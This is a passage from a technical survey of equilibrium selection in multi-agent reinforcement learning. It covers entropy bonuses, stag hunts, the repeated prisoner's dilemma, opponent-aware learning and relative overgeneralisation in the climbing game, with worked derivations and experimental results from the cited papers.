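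The same procedure works in every shared-reward game with two agents, two actions each and two strict equilibria of different value. Without a bonus, learners cross the line $p+q=1$ only towards the better equilibrium. The bonus does not change this, whatever its weight $w$, because the two agents' entropy terms cancel where $q=1-p$. Learners that start from uniform play stay on the better equilibrium's side of the line while the designer lowers $w$, and reach the optimum when $w$ is zero.

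*Phi-Actor-Critic* (2026), a deep-learning method for agents with different rewards, uses this kind of schedule on larger problems. It enforces a high entropy target during a warm-up phase and then lowers the entropy linearly. The stated reason is that agents cannot regret actions they have never explored.

### A guarantee for strong bonuses

Zhang and colleagues, whose 2026 paper supplied the 2-1-0 example, prove a general convergence result for softmax learners on a network. Their Theorem 5 concerns the objective

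$$J(\theta)+\iota\sum_i\sum_{s_i}\omega_i(s_i)\,H(\pi_i(\cdot\mid s_i)),$$

where $\iota$ is the strength of the bonus and the designer fixes the state weights $\omega_i(s_i)$ in advance. Theoretical work more often weights each state by how often the current policies visit it, but Zhang and colleagues point out that the fixed form is more popular in practice.

The theorem makes two demands beyond the paper's usual conditions on mixing, value estimates and the influence of distant agents:

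- The strength must satisfy $\iota>\bar L_J/\omega_{\min}$, where $\bar L_J$ bounds how sharply the original return can curve upwards and $\omega_{\min}$ is the smallest state weight.
- Every agent must keep the probability of every action above some $\delta>0$ throughout learning.

With suitably decreasing step sizes, the expected shortfall of the final policy after $T$ updates then shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/2}\log T$, down to an error from approximating the action values and from letting each agent use only nearby information. Without a bonus, the paper bounds only the size of the gradient, and only on average over the updates or at the best one.

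The proof generalises the concavity calculation above, but with much looser constants. Even with the exact curvature of the 2-1-0 game, its method requires a weight of 1.5 instead of 0.75. For this game, the explicit formula for $\bar L_J$ in the appendix gives a threshold of about 160. With a bonus that strong, each agent would play $a$ 50.08% of the time and the team would earn 0.751, almost the same as under uniform play. More states raise the threshold further, because $\omega_{\min}$ is at most one divided by an agent's number of states.

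The shortfall in the theorem is measured from the best regularised value among the product policies in the explored region, not from the best reward. This difference matters in the paper's example with hidden states L, middle and R. Swapping left and right there changes neither the reward nor the entropy, so once the regularised objective is strictly concave, its only peak must be at $p=\tfrac12$, where the agent chooses left half the time. By direct calculation, this is the only peak once the entropy weight reaches 8/9. The learners then converge to the regularised optimum, as the theorem guarantees, but that policy has the lowest reward of any available.

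Zhang and colleagues call the bonus "a remedy rather than a universal fix" because their guarantee requires it to be strong. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) also require a strong bonus in *Linear Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient in Games with Entropy Regularization*. They prove that, with a sufficiently strong bonus, independent natural gradient converges to the quantal response equilibrium, and the error shrinks by a constant factor per update. But a bonus that strong prevents this equilibrium from approximating a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

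### One policy that respects every symmetry

The argument that a unique solution must be symmetric applies far beyond the example with L and R. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer et al., 2025) studies finite-horizon team problems in which each agent sees only part of the state, and proves that every such problem has a finite threshold for the entropy weight. Above this threshold, softmax learners that follow the exact gradient in continuous time reach the same joint policy from any start. That policy respects every symmetry of the problem, meaning every relabelling of states, actions and observations that leaves the problem unchanged.

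The proof starts from an infinitely strong bonus, where uniform play is the only stationary point and attracts all nearby policies. When the weight is finite but large, there is still only one stationary point, now close to uniform play, and it still attracts all nearby policies. Whenever an action's logit falls too low, the bonus raises it again, so all learners eventually enter the region around that point. A symmetry maps stationary points to stationary points, so it must map the only one to itself.

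An earlier version of the theorem also covered noisy gradient estimates and finite step sizes. Forkel and colleagues withdrew that part in an erratum because they had made a mistake in constructing the Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the limit that must keep decreasing for the proof to work. They still conjecture that the claim is true. Theorem 5 of Zhang and colleagues does cover noisy finite steps, but it assumes the minimum action probability $\delta$, whereas in Forkel and colleagues' theorem the bonus itself keeps the probabilities away from zero.

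The effect of an entropy bonus depends on its exact form. In Forkel and colleagues' version, agents seek entropy in the states they visit but ignore how their actions affect which states come next. The full maximum-entropy objective includes that effect, and a stronger bonus can then make the problem worse. In their counterexample, two agents receive 2 if both play action 1 or both play action 2, −2 if one plays action 1 and the other plays action 2, and 1 if either plays action 3. A reward of 2 also leads to a second round with ten equivalent actions. That round offers extra entropy, so a larger entropy weight strengthens the incentive to settle on action 1 or action 2, and two incompatible optima remain at any weight. *Maximum Entropy Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proposes the maximum-entropy objective to reduce convergence to suboptimal policies in teams, but the counterexample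 shows a limit to this approach.

An entropy bonus that keeps the agents' policies symmetric can rule out the team's best policies. In the XOR game, two agents earn 1 if they choose different actions. Uniform play earns 1/2 on average and is a saddle point without the bonus, but a bonus weight of 1/2 or more makes it the only maximum of the regularized objective. At lower weights it remains a saddle, and the agents leave it for an optimum if their policies differ at all.

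Forkel and colleagues use another remedy, in which each agent switches to its most probable action after training. In the 2-1-0 game, this restores the full reward of 2 for any entropy weight above 0.32. It fails when actions tie for most probable. For example, if matching on three actions gives rewards of 3, 3 and 2, a strong bonus leaves the first two equally probable, so the agents still mismatch half the time and average 1.5. Always playing the third action would also treat the first two alike, and would give a reward of 2.

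A strong bonus can also lower the return of a good plan during training. In another of their games, Alice sees a cat or a dog and can reveal it to Bob for a penalty. The team gains 10 if Bob names the animal correctly and loses 10 if he names the wrong one, and either player can stop the game for a reward of 1. When the penalty is 3, some bonus weights lead to the best policy that respects the symmetry, which earns 7. When the penalty is 8, that policy earns 2, but a bonus strong enough to remove the incompatible conventions makes Bob so unreliable that revealing the animal returns less than 1 on average, so Alice stops the game instead.

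Designers who want agents to work with unfamiliar partners may accept these drawbacks. Forkel and colleagues trained agents with independent PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, to play two-player Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. With an entropy bonus weight of 0.01, agents scored 24.51 with their training partners but 15.45 with partners from other training runs. With a weight of 0.05, the scores were 24.48 and 24.45. In Yokai, another cooperative game, the difference disappeared only when the bonus was so strong that the agents could hardly learn. These experiments measure how well separately trained agents play together. They provide little evidence about escaping inferior equilibria, because the Hanabi agents already scored well with their training partners at the lower weight.

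### When lowering the bonus leads to the inferior equilibrium

The entropy bonus has zero gradient when an agent plays two actions equally often, since $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=0$ at $p=\tfrac12$. If both agents are at that point, only their rewards determine which way they move. In a symmetric game, learners that start with a very strong bonus therefore end up favoring the action that does better against a partner who plays both actions equally often, and they continue to favor it as the bonus is lowered.

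Take the earlier variant of the 2-1-0 game in which an agent that plays $a$ alone loses 3 while its partner gets 0. Agent 1's derivative is now

$$6q-4-w\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

At uniform play it equals −1. Swapping the action names makes the reward part exactly twice that of the original game, so the same path is mirrored and occurs at twice the weight. At $w=1.5$ the only peak is at $p=q\approx0.09$, and lowering $w$ leads to $(b,b)$, where each agent earns 1.

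A strong enough bonus can even destroy a good outcome. The peak near $(a,a)$ disappears at $w\approx0.64$. If the designer raises the bonus above that level, agents that already earn 2 each drift towards $b$, and they stay there after the designer removes the bonus.

Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, simulated learners that follow replicator dynamics with an entropy bonus in a stag hunt, a game with the same conflict between a safe action and a better joint one. Raising the bonus and then lowering it to zero moved the learners permanently from the better equilibrium to the inferior one. They also prove that a phase of exploration can increase every agent's final reward by an arbitrarily large factor in some potential games and reduce it by an arbitrarily large factor in others. Exploration by a single agent can be enough to cause such a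 change.

Economists have studied the same path as a way to choose between equilibria. *Equilibrium notions and framing effects* (2010) describes a unique branch of quantal response equilibria that starts at uniform play and ends at one Nash equilibrium as the noise vanishes. According to *A dynamic homotopy interpretation of the logistic quantal response equilibrium correspondence*, that endpoint is the risk-dominant equilibrium in two-by-two games, under a monotonicity condition. Zhang and Hofbauer (2016) show that the path need not select the risk-dominant equilibrium. For example, if a log barrier replaces entropy, the path leads to the equilibrium with the larger sum of square roots of the payoffs. *Logarithmic Tracing and Equilibrium Selection in Asymmetric Coordination Games* (2026) also derives a criterion for the log barrier, but that criterion does not carry over to the entropy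 bonus.

*Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (2017) shows that in coordination games where the agents have different weights, the weight the designer chooses for one agent can determine which action the other ends up with on this branch.

A shared reward does not prevent the failure once a team has more than two agents. In the game from *Knowing What Not to Do*, four agents earn 1 if they all play action 1, and otherwise lose 1 for each agent that plays it. If all play action 1 with the same probability $p$, each agent's derivative with the bonus is

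$$5p^3-1-w\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

which is −0.375 at uniform play. Lowering a strong bonus therefore takes the team to a reward of 0. A team that starts at the optimum keeps close to it only while $w$ stays below about 1.2.

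## Stag hunt and repeated prisoner's dilemma: which equilibrium self-interested learners reach

When two agents share a reward and have two actions each, the better of two strict equilibria always has the larger basin of attraction. When the agents have separate rewards, learning can lead them to one equilibrium from most starting points even if both prefer the other.

In the stag hunt, the standard example, two agents each choose to hunt a stag or to forage. If both hunt, each earns 2. Foraging earns 1 whatever the other agent does, and an agent that hunts alone earns $g$, which is less than 1. The game has two strict equilibria, one where both agents hunt and one where both forage, and each agent earns more when both hunt.

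Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities with which agents 1 and 2 hunt. Hunting earns agent 1 an average of $2q+g(1-q)$, so its derivative is

$$\frac{\partial J_1}{\partial p}=2q+g(1-q)-1=(2-g)\left(q-\frac{1-g}{2-g}\right).$$

Each agent moves towards hunting only if the other hunts with probability above $q^*=(1-g)/(2-g)$. As in the 2-1-0 game, direct learners with small steps end at the upper equilibrium if $p+q$ starts above $2q^*$ and at the lower one if it starts below.

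| Reward for hunting alone | Threshold $q^*$ | Uniform starts that end with both hunting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50% |
| −1 | 0.67 | 22% |
| −2 | 0.75 | 12.5% |
| −6 | 0.875 | 3.1% |
| −10 | 0.92 | 1.4% |

*Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) uses the last three versions as its low-, medium- and high-risk settings. The reward for hunting together is 2 in every row. Only the reward for a mismatch changes, and neither equilibrium involves a mismatch, so each equilibrium has the same payoff in every row.

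### Why the worse equilibrium can have the larger basin

This stag hunt has a potential, so the learners do climb a single function. One version of it is

$$\Phi(p,q)=pq+(1-g)(1-p)(1-q).$$

The potential at each equilibrium equals the payoff an agent would lose if it alone switched actions. An agent that stops hunting while its partner hunts loses $2-1=1$, and one that stops foraging while its partner forages loses $1-g$. If $g$ is negative, the potential is higher where both forage, even though both agents earn less there.

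At $g=-1$ the potential is 1 where both agents hunt, 2 where both forage and 0 where their actions differ. These are the payoffs of the 2-1-0 game, with hunting in place of $b$, so the learners make the same updates as in that game. From 78% of uniform starts they reach the global maximum of the potential, where both forage. If the agents shared a reward, this would be the best outcome, because the potential would be that reward. In the stag hunt, each agent gets 1 from this outcome and would get 2 if both hunted.

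The height of the potential also decides which equilibrium is risk-dominant. *Emergent Prosociality* compares equilibria by multiplying the two agents' losses from deviating, which gives 1 for hunting and $(1-g)^2$ for foraging. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, point out that the risk-dominant equilibrium of a symmetric two-action game has the larger basin. (A footnote of theirs reverses the inequality: hunting is risk-dominant when the threshold is below one half, not above it.)

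Deep-learning methods have the same difficulty even in the matrix game. In *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021) gave each agent 4 for hunting together, 3 for foraging while the other hunts and 1 for foraging together. The reward for hunting alone ranged from −5 to −100. Over ten runs per setting, PPO rarely reached the hunting equilibrium, and did so less often as the penalty grew.

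Their theorem gives an upper bound on the chance of reaching the hunting equilibrium from a uniformly random start. Let $\rho$ be a player's loss from leaving the hunting equilibrium unilaterally, divided by the loss from leaving the foraging one unilaterally. The bound is $(2\rho+\rho^2)/(1+\rho)^2$, the share of starts where at least one player's probability of hunting is above the threshold. For direct learners, the share of starts that succeed is only $2\rho^2/(1+\rho)^2$, because most starts with just one probability above the threshold also fail. When the payoff for hunting alone is −20, the bound is 8.9% and the true share is 0.4%, so reaching the hunting equilibrium by random restarts would take about 240 of them on average.

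### Changing the rewards during training

Because the problem lies in each agent's objective, one remedy is to change it. Peysakhovich and Lerer give an agent the objective $(1-\alpha)R_i+\alpha R_j$, where $R_i$ is its own reward and $R_j$ its partner's. They prove that the hunting equilibrium's basin of attraction grows as either agent's $\alpha$ increases.

In the stag hunt with $g=-1$, if both agents set $\alpha=\tfrac12$, each climbs the average of the two rewards, which is 2 for hunting together, 1 for foraging together and 0 for a mismatch. This is the 2-1-0 game with hunting in place of $a$, so 78% of starts lead to hunting, up from 22% when each agent follows only its own reward. If only agent 1 sets $\alpha=\tfrac12$, the two derivatives are $3q-1$ and $3p-2$, the boundary between the two outcomes is $p+q=1$, and half of all starts lead to hunting. A selfish designer who controls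 one agent could therefore still gain by making it give weight to the other agent's reward.

In Peysakhovich and Lerer's experiments with softmax learners, one prosocial agent helped almost as much as two. In larger groups, the benefit depended on how the agents were connected. With five agents in a star network, making the central agent prosocial made a large difference, but when all five were connected to each other, making several prosocial sometimes helped little.

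Tang and colleagues keep the agents selfish but train them on many stag hunts with randomly drawn payoffs. They then test the resulting policies in the original game and continue training the best pair there. The hunting policies survive this last phase because hunting is a strict equilibrium of the original game. For payoffs drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, they put the chance that at least one of $N$ runs finds hunting at $1-0.6^N$ or more. A direct count gives a success rate of 3/8 per run, so the chance is $1-0.625^N$, which is slightly lower but still 99% for ten runs. The method works only if someone can evaluate the finished policies and assign the best pair to both agents.

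### Cooperation that depends on a signal

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, mutual betrayal is the only equilibrium, but repeating the game can create a better one. *Gradient play in stochastic games* tests a repeated version with two states. Each agent receives −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both betray. If only one cooperates, it receives −3 and its partner receives 0. The state signals whether both agents cooperated in the previous round, and this signal is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$.

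Always betraying remains a strict equilibrium. A second one is to cooperate after a good signal and betray after a bad one. An agent that betrays after a good signal gains 1 immediately, but the next signal will probably be bad, and its partner will then betray. Cooperating after a good signal is therefore better if $\gamma(1-2\varepsilon)>\tfrac12$. At the experiment's discount factor of 0.95, this holds for any error rate $\varepsilon$ below about 24%.

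The experiment used a restricted range of starting policies. Both agents began by always betraying after a bad signal and cooperating after a good one with a probability drawn uniformly between 0.6 and 1. They then followed exact gradients. They ended up cooperating in 47.8% of trials at a signal error of 0.1, 66.3% at 0.05 and 77.4% at 0.01. Each figure is an average over ten batches of 100 trials, with standard deviations between 3 and 5 percentage points.

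These percentages can be derived by hand. Let $p$ and $q$ be the agents' probabilities of cooperating after a good signal, and let $k=\gamma(1-2\varepsilon)$. As long as both betray after a bad signal, agent 1's averaged value for cooperating after a good one exceeds its value for betraying by

$$\frac{2kq^2-1}{1-kpq}.$$

Agent 1 therefore moves towards cooperation only if $q>1/\sqrt{2k}$. The partner's probability enters squared because the partner has to cooperate twice: now, to produce a good signal, and in the next round, to reward it. The denominator is the same for both agents, so it affects their speed but not their path, and with small steps the boundary between the basins is

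$$p^2+pq+q^2=\frac{3}{2k}.$$

| Signal error | Threshold for $q$ | Calculated share, starts from 0.6 to 1 | Share in the experiment | Calculated share, starts from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 46% | 47.8% | 7% |
| 0.05 | 0.76 | 67% | 66.3% | 11% |
| 0.01 | 0.73 | 78% | 77.4% | 15% |

The last column still assumes that both agents betray after a bad signal. Even so, the cooperative basin is much smaller than it first appears from the experiment's percentages. Agents that start by cooperating half the time after a good signal always end in mutual betrayal, however accurate the signal. A more accurate signal enlarges the basin, but the threshold stays above 0.70 even for perfectly patient agents with a perfect signal.

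### Learners that anticipate each other's learning

An ordinary policy gradient treats the partner's policy as fixed, even though the partner is also learning and its next update depends on what the agent does now. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina et al., 2026) studies whether accounting for this dependence leads learners to better equilibria. It uses Meta-MAPG, in which each agent differentiates its return through several anticipated updates. This adds two corrections to the ordinary gradient. The own-learning term accounts for the agent's influence on its own later updates, and the peer-learning term accounts for its influence on the other agents' later updates.

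Looking one update ahead is enough to see what the peer-learning term does. Suppose agent 1 expects agent 2 to take a gradient step of size $\eta$. To first order in $\eta$, agent 1's gradient then gains the term

$$\eta\,\frac{\partial^2J_2}{\partial p\,\partial q}\,\frac{\partial J_1}{\partial q}.$$

The second derivative measures how strongly agent 1's policy changes the direction in which agent 2 learns. The last factor measures how a change in agent 2's policy affects agent 1's expected reward. In the stag hunt with $g=-1$, these factors equal 3 and $3p$, so the term is $9\eta p$. It is positive because hunting more gives the partner a reason to hunt more, which benefits agent 1. If both agents use the correction with $\eta=0.1$, the boundary between the basins moves from $p+q=4/3$ to about 1.03, and the share of starting points that lead to hunting rises from 22% to 47%. The own-learning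 term is zero because each agent's reward is linear in its own probability of hunting.

Shcherbinin and colleagues measured the effect on a stag hunt with a grid of 441 starting policies. Ordinary policy gradient reached cooperation from 27.0% of them and Meta-MAPG from 42.6%. Meta-MAPG gained 72 starting policies, mostly near the boundary of the region where ordinary policy gradient reaches cooperation, and lost none. Scaling up the ordinary gradient to match the size of Meta-MAPG's early updates produced cooperation from only 27.2%, so larger steps do not explain the gain.

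To find out which correction matters, they removed each in turn and ran 100 random starts per method:

| Method | Stag hunt: runs reaching cooperation | Iterated prisoner's dilemma: runs reaching cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | 27% | 8% |
| With own-learning term only | 27% | 8% |
| With peer-learning term only | 42% | 32% |
| With both terms | 42% | 37% |

The difference between 32% and 37% is well within the statistical uncertainty. The gain from the peer-learning term in the prisoner's dilemma is not.

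At an equilibrium where the ordinary gradients vanish, the own-learning term also vanishes, but the peer-learning term generally does not. Agents that keep using the correction can therefore converge to a nearby joint policy that is not an equilibrium of the game. Shcherbinin and colleagues propose using the correction early in training and then reducing it to zero. If the agents are by then close enough to a suitably stable equilibrium, ordinary policy gradient converges to it, by the local guarantee of Giannou and colleagues.

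In the stag hunt, switching the correction off later made no detectable difference. Over 80 runs, 42.5% reached cooperation when it was switched off and 41.25% when it stayed constant, against 31.25% with no correction. This is unsurprising because a small correction cannot outweigh the loss from deviating at a strict equilibrium. The paper's theorem on enlarged basins assumes that the equilibrium lies at finite parameters, but softmax puts the two pure equilibria of a stag hunt at infinite logits, so the support for the method in this game is experimental.

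The evidence for neural networks is weak. Shcherbinin and colleagues added a simplified form of the corrections to independent PPO and ran each variant 25 times on several tasks. In the Overcooked kitchen game, on a layout where neither cook can make soup alone, the peer-learning variant had the highest average score, 4.77 against 3.10 for plain PPO. However, a single run that scored 117 accounts for nearly all of that average, and the median was zero for every variant. Plain PPO learned the task in more runs, though never as well as in that single run. The variant that switched its corrections off after a fixed time never learned the task, perhaps because the agents were not yet near a good equilibrium when the corrections stopped. The variants showed no clear differences on three communication and navigation tasks, and in a neural version of the prisoner's dilemma every method ended in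 mutual defection.

### How the speed of learning changes the cooperative basin

For exact policy gradient with small steps, the step size changes how fast learners move but not where they end up. This is not true of every learning rule. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues, 2026) analyses a value-based learner, which estimates what each action is worth and usually plays the one with the highest estimate. This learner does not follow a policy gradient, and its behaviour changes only when one estimate overtakes another.

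Their game is a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the state records, without error, whether both agents cooperated in the last round. For intermediate discount factors, it has the same two equilibria as the version with a noisy signal: always defecting, and cooperating only after mutual cooperation. After each batch of experience, an agent updates the values it acts on by moving them a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the newly learned ones. With some probability, called inertia, it skips the update.

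If $\alpha=1$, each update jumps to the best response, and the cooperative equilibrium attracts exactly a quarter of random starts, regardless of inertia. For smaller $\alpha$, Martucci and colleagues prove only that the share lies between 1/16 and 3/4, with narrower bounds when $\alpha$ and inertia are very small. With rewards of 0.8 for mutual cooperation, 0.5 for mutual defection, 1 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone, the share is between 34% and 69% when agents are very patient and rarely explore.

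Suppose one agent always defects and the other cooperates after mutual cooperation. Each would do better by adopting the other's policy, so they reach the cooperative equilibrium if the defector switches first and mutual defection if the other agent does. If policies change in jumps, the two outcomes are equally likely. With gradual updates, the agent whose new policy has the larger advantage updates its values faster and tends to switch first. In the limit of patient agents that rarely explore, this is almost always the defector, so slower learning favours cooperation. Other rewards and discount factors reverse the advantage, and slower learning then favours defection.

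In simulations with exact values, one setting raised the cooperative share by nearly 150% relative to jumps. Inertia mattered mainly at intermediate learning rates. Lowering $\alpha$ to stabilise training may therefore also change which equilibrium the agents reach.

### When learners never settle

In all these cases learning settles on a joint policy, even if the agents would get higher returns from another. When the game has a potential function, small exact gradient updates keep increasing it, so the agents can never return to a joint policy they have left. In games without a potential function, the agents may cycle through the same joint policies.

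Matching pennies is a minimal example. Agent 1 earns 1 if the actions match and −1 if they differ, and agent 2 earns the opposite. If $u$ and $v$ are the deviations of agent 1's and agent 2's probabilities of playing heads from one half, the payoff derivatives are $4v$ for agent 1 and $-4u$ for agent 2. Agent 1 adjusts its policy to match agent 2's, while agent 2 adjusts to avoid a match, so their joint policy circles the only equilibrium. With a finite step size $\eta$, it spirals outwards, because each update multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by $1+16\eta^2$ until a probability reaches 0 or 1. Mazumdar and colleagues emphasise that the agents' combined update in such a game is not the gradient of any function, so it can follow periodic orbits, which are impossible for single-objective gradient ascent with small steps.

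*Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) finds the same behaviour in a standard family of control problems. Several agents control one system whose next state is a linear function of its current state and their inputs. Each agent sets its input as a linear function of the state to minimise its own quadratic cost. The paper proves that, if the starting states vary in every direction, the stationary points among the policies that keep the system stable are exactly the Nash equilibria. Learners in these games therefore cannot stall at a point where one of them could lower its cost by changing only its own policy.

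Independent policy-gradient learners may fail to reach an equilibrium, because in some games it is a saddle, which they almost surely avoid. Mazumdar and colleagues started pairs of learners close to the equilibrium in two such games, with a step size of 0.05. Both pairs moved away and settled into a cycle, and the learners in a three-agent game behaved similarly.

A cycle differs from a stall because the updates stay large and some agent can always improve its return by changing its policy alone. A larger disturbance or a better starting point can free learners from a stall, but in the two games that Mazumdar and colleagues studied in detail, different starting points led to the same cycle. Averaging the policies over time did not recover the equilibrium either.

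## The climbing game and experiments with neural-network agents

Once they have a third action, two exact learners who share a reward can fail even from uniform play. In the climbing game, which Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier introduced in 1998, both agents receive the same reward:

| | Agent 2 plays $a$ | Agent 2 plays $b$ | Agent 2 plays $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays $a$ | 11 | −30 | 0 |
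| Agent 1 plays $b$ | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent 1 plays $c$ | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The optimum is $(a,a)$, and $(b,b)$ is an inferior strict equilibrium. Against a partner who plays at random, agent 1's average rewards for $a$, $b$ and $c$ are −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7, and agent 2's are −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7. Both agents therefore move towards $c$. They then leave $(c,c)$ because agent 1 can raise the reward from 5 to 6 by switching to $b$, and agent 2 can then raise it to 7 by also switching to $b$. At $(b,b)$, neither agent can improve the reward alone.

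For example, two direct learners with exact gradients and a step size of 0.01 both stop playing $a$ after about 12 updates. Agent 1 then shifts slowly towards $b$, and agent 2 follows once agent 1 plays $b$ more than five-sixths of the time. They settle on $(b,b)$ after about 340 updates, with the reward rising throughout the run.

This effect is called relative overgeneralisation. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) traces it to work by R. Paul Wiegand in 2004. An agent judges an action by its average payoff against partners who have not yet learned to coordinate. If agent 2 plays $b$ and $c$ equally often, it has to play $a$ more than 61% of the time before $a$ becomes agent 1's best choice.

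*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* attributes relative overgeneralisation to learners preferring the risk-dominant equilibrium to the one with the higher payoff. That account does not fit the climbing game. If the agents could play only $a$ and $b$, then $a$ would average −9.5 against a random partner and $b$ would average −11.5, so $(a,a)$ would be both the higher-payoff and the risk-dominant equilibrium. Exact learners would reach it from uniform play. They fail in the full game because of $c$, an action that neither strict equilibrium uses. Both agents shift toward $c$ while they are still playing nearly at random, and by the time they leave it they no longer play $a$.

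### Neural networks on the same small games

In *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020) trained nine methods on the climbing game, with 25 rounds per episode and five runs per method. Independent PPO and MAPPO, a version of PPO with a centralised critic, both scored 175 in every run, which is 7 per round. The optimum would have given 275.

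Independent Q-learning, a value-based method, averaged 195 with a reported spread of 67.8. Two runs at 11 per round, one at 7 and two at 5 would give exactly this mean and standard deviation, so some of its runs probably found the optimum.

The same study used Claus and Boutilier's penalty game. Both agents receive 10 if one plays $a$ and the other plays $c$, 2 if both play $b$, and a penalty $k$ if both play $a$ or both play $c$. All other combinations give 0. Against a random partner, $a$ and $c$ each average $(10+k)/3$ and $b$ averages $2/3$, so $b$ looks better whenever $k$ is below −8. The results of independent PPO fit this threshold:

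| Game | Average of an optimal action against a random partner | Average of the best other action | Reward per round | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing | −6.3 | 1.7 | 7 | 11 |
| Penalty, $k=0$ | 3.3 | 0.7 | 10 | 10 |
| Penalty, $k=-25$ | −5.0 | 0.7 | 2 | 10 |
| Penalty, $k=-100$ | −30.0 | 0.7 | 2 | 10 |

Because the payoffs are known and the learners stop exactly at the predicted equilibria, these experiments show why the learners stall.

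*Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht, 2022) conflicts with the figures above, reporting that MAPPO reached the optimum of the penalty game at $k=-100$. Its experiments built on the same codebase but gave each agent its own network, whereas the agents behind those figures share one network and receive their own number as an input. Neither study tests whether this explains the different results. Both found that MAPPO stalled in the climbing game. Christianos and colleagues found the same in a three-agent version, where agent 1's actions earn average rewards of −8.8, −2.6 and 1.2 when its partners act at random.

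Extra noise did not help. Zhao and colleagues tested a variant of MAPPO that adds random noise to its advantage estimates, and MAVEN, which explores by giving all agents a common random signal. Both scored 175 in the climbing game, and 50 in the penalty game at every penalty from −25 to −100.

An inferior local optimum does not by itself make failure likely. In *Towards Global Optimality in Cooperative MARL with the Transformation And Distillation Framework*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2022) prove that some tasks have a positive-volume region of starting parameters from which policy-gradient agents with small steps converge to a suboptimal policy. In their example, agents receive 10, 5 or 1 for matching on one of three actions and −30 for any mismatch. Against a partner who chooses uniformly at random, the actions have average rewards of −16.7, −18.3 and −19.7. The optimal action therefore has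 the highest average reward, and learners with exact gradients that start from uniform play succeed. The theorem does not specify how large the region of bad starts is.

Another of their games is more like the climbing game. Both agents receive 8 if both play their first action, −12 if only one does, and 0 otherwise. Against a partner who plays uniformly at random, the first action averages −5.3 and each of the other two averages −4. MAPPO learned to avoid the first action and spread its play over the four combinations worth 0. These mixed strategies form a plateau of equilibria like the one in Boutilier's game with the safe and risky branches.

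### When the batch misleads the agents

In the 2-1-0 game, large steps could take learners to the inferior equilibrium even though the expected gradient pointed towards the optimum. *Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies* (Corrado and Hanna, 2025) shows that small batches can have the same effect. In its example, both agents receive 12 if they both play $A$ and 2 if they both play $B$. If they choose different actions, the agent that played $A$ gets 0 and the other gets 6. When both choose uniformly at random, $A$ averages 6 and $B$ averages 4, so both agents should move towards $A$.

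Suppose the agents play four rounds and choose different actions in every round, with each agent playing $A$ twice and $B$ twice. Each agent's action frequencies then match its policy exactly. But $A$ always earned 0 and $B$ always earned 6 in this batch, so both agents move towards $B$. Neither agent can detect the error from its own actions because the error is in how often the combinations of their actions occurred.

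By direct count, an agent's estimated gradient points the wrong way in 26% of four-round batches, even with exact advantages. With 100 rounds per batch, the figure falls to about 1%.

Corrado and Hanna's remedy, CoSER, is a central sampler that makes under-represented joint actions more likely during data collection, while the agents still update separately. To isolate sampling error, Corrado and Hanna rescaled the rewards in some games so that the expected gradient at uniform play pointed towards cooperation. They note that it originally pointed away from cooperation in most of the games. Over 100 runs per method with MAPPO, central sampling raised the success rate by 15 percentage points in a small grid world, 19 in a boulder-pushing task and 10 in a foraging task. Correcting each agent's sampling separately lowered the success rate by 20 points in the grid world and barely helped elsewhere.

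The gain depends on batch size. CoSER can correct an imbalance only when the agents revisit a similar state before the next update. With little data per update, this rarely happens, so the method behaves much like ordinary sampling.

The study also gives some idea of how common the problem is in small games. There are 21 structurally distinct games in which two agents have two actions each and agree on the best outcome. Five of them have an inferior equilibrium. Ordinary sampling succeeded in at least 95% of runs in every game except three of these five.

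### Judging an action by a better partner

If averaging over a partner's bad replies causes the trouble, an agent could give those replies less weight. Zhao and colleagues do this by changing one line of MAPPO to set negative advantage estimates to zero. Agents then reinforce actions that turn out well but do not actively suppress those that turn out badly. Their method, OptiMAPPO, scored 275 in the climbing game and 250 in the penalty game at every penalty tested.

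An optimal policy provably remains a fixed point of the new update, but this does not rule out other fixed points. Near $(b,b)$ in the climbing game, for example, clipping is not enough to move the agents away from $b$. If each plays $a$ 1% of the time and $b$ otherwise, the expected reward is 6.27. Both agents play $b$ in about 98% of rounds and earn 7, an advantage of 0.73. After clipping, the advantage still averages 0.72 for $b$ and only 0.05 for $a$.

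Whether agents that start from uniform play succeed depends on the critic. In a worked example with natural gradient and small steps, the agents reach a reward of 11 if the critic always predicts zero, because clipping then turns each −30 into a 0. If the critic always predicts the team's exact expected reward, they end at a reward of 7. Zhao and colleagues describe the value function their agents learned in these games as uninformative, so an inaccurate critic may have contributed to the good result.

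*Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies a related update in a grid world where two agents do best by meeting at position 2. Meeting at position 4 is a worse equilibrium, but the agents lose less there if one of them deviates. Ordinary learners concentrated on position 4, while optimistic learners did better. The researchers computed every action value exactly in this test, so estimation error cannot explain the difference.

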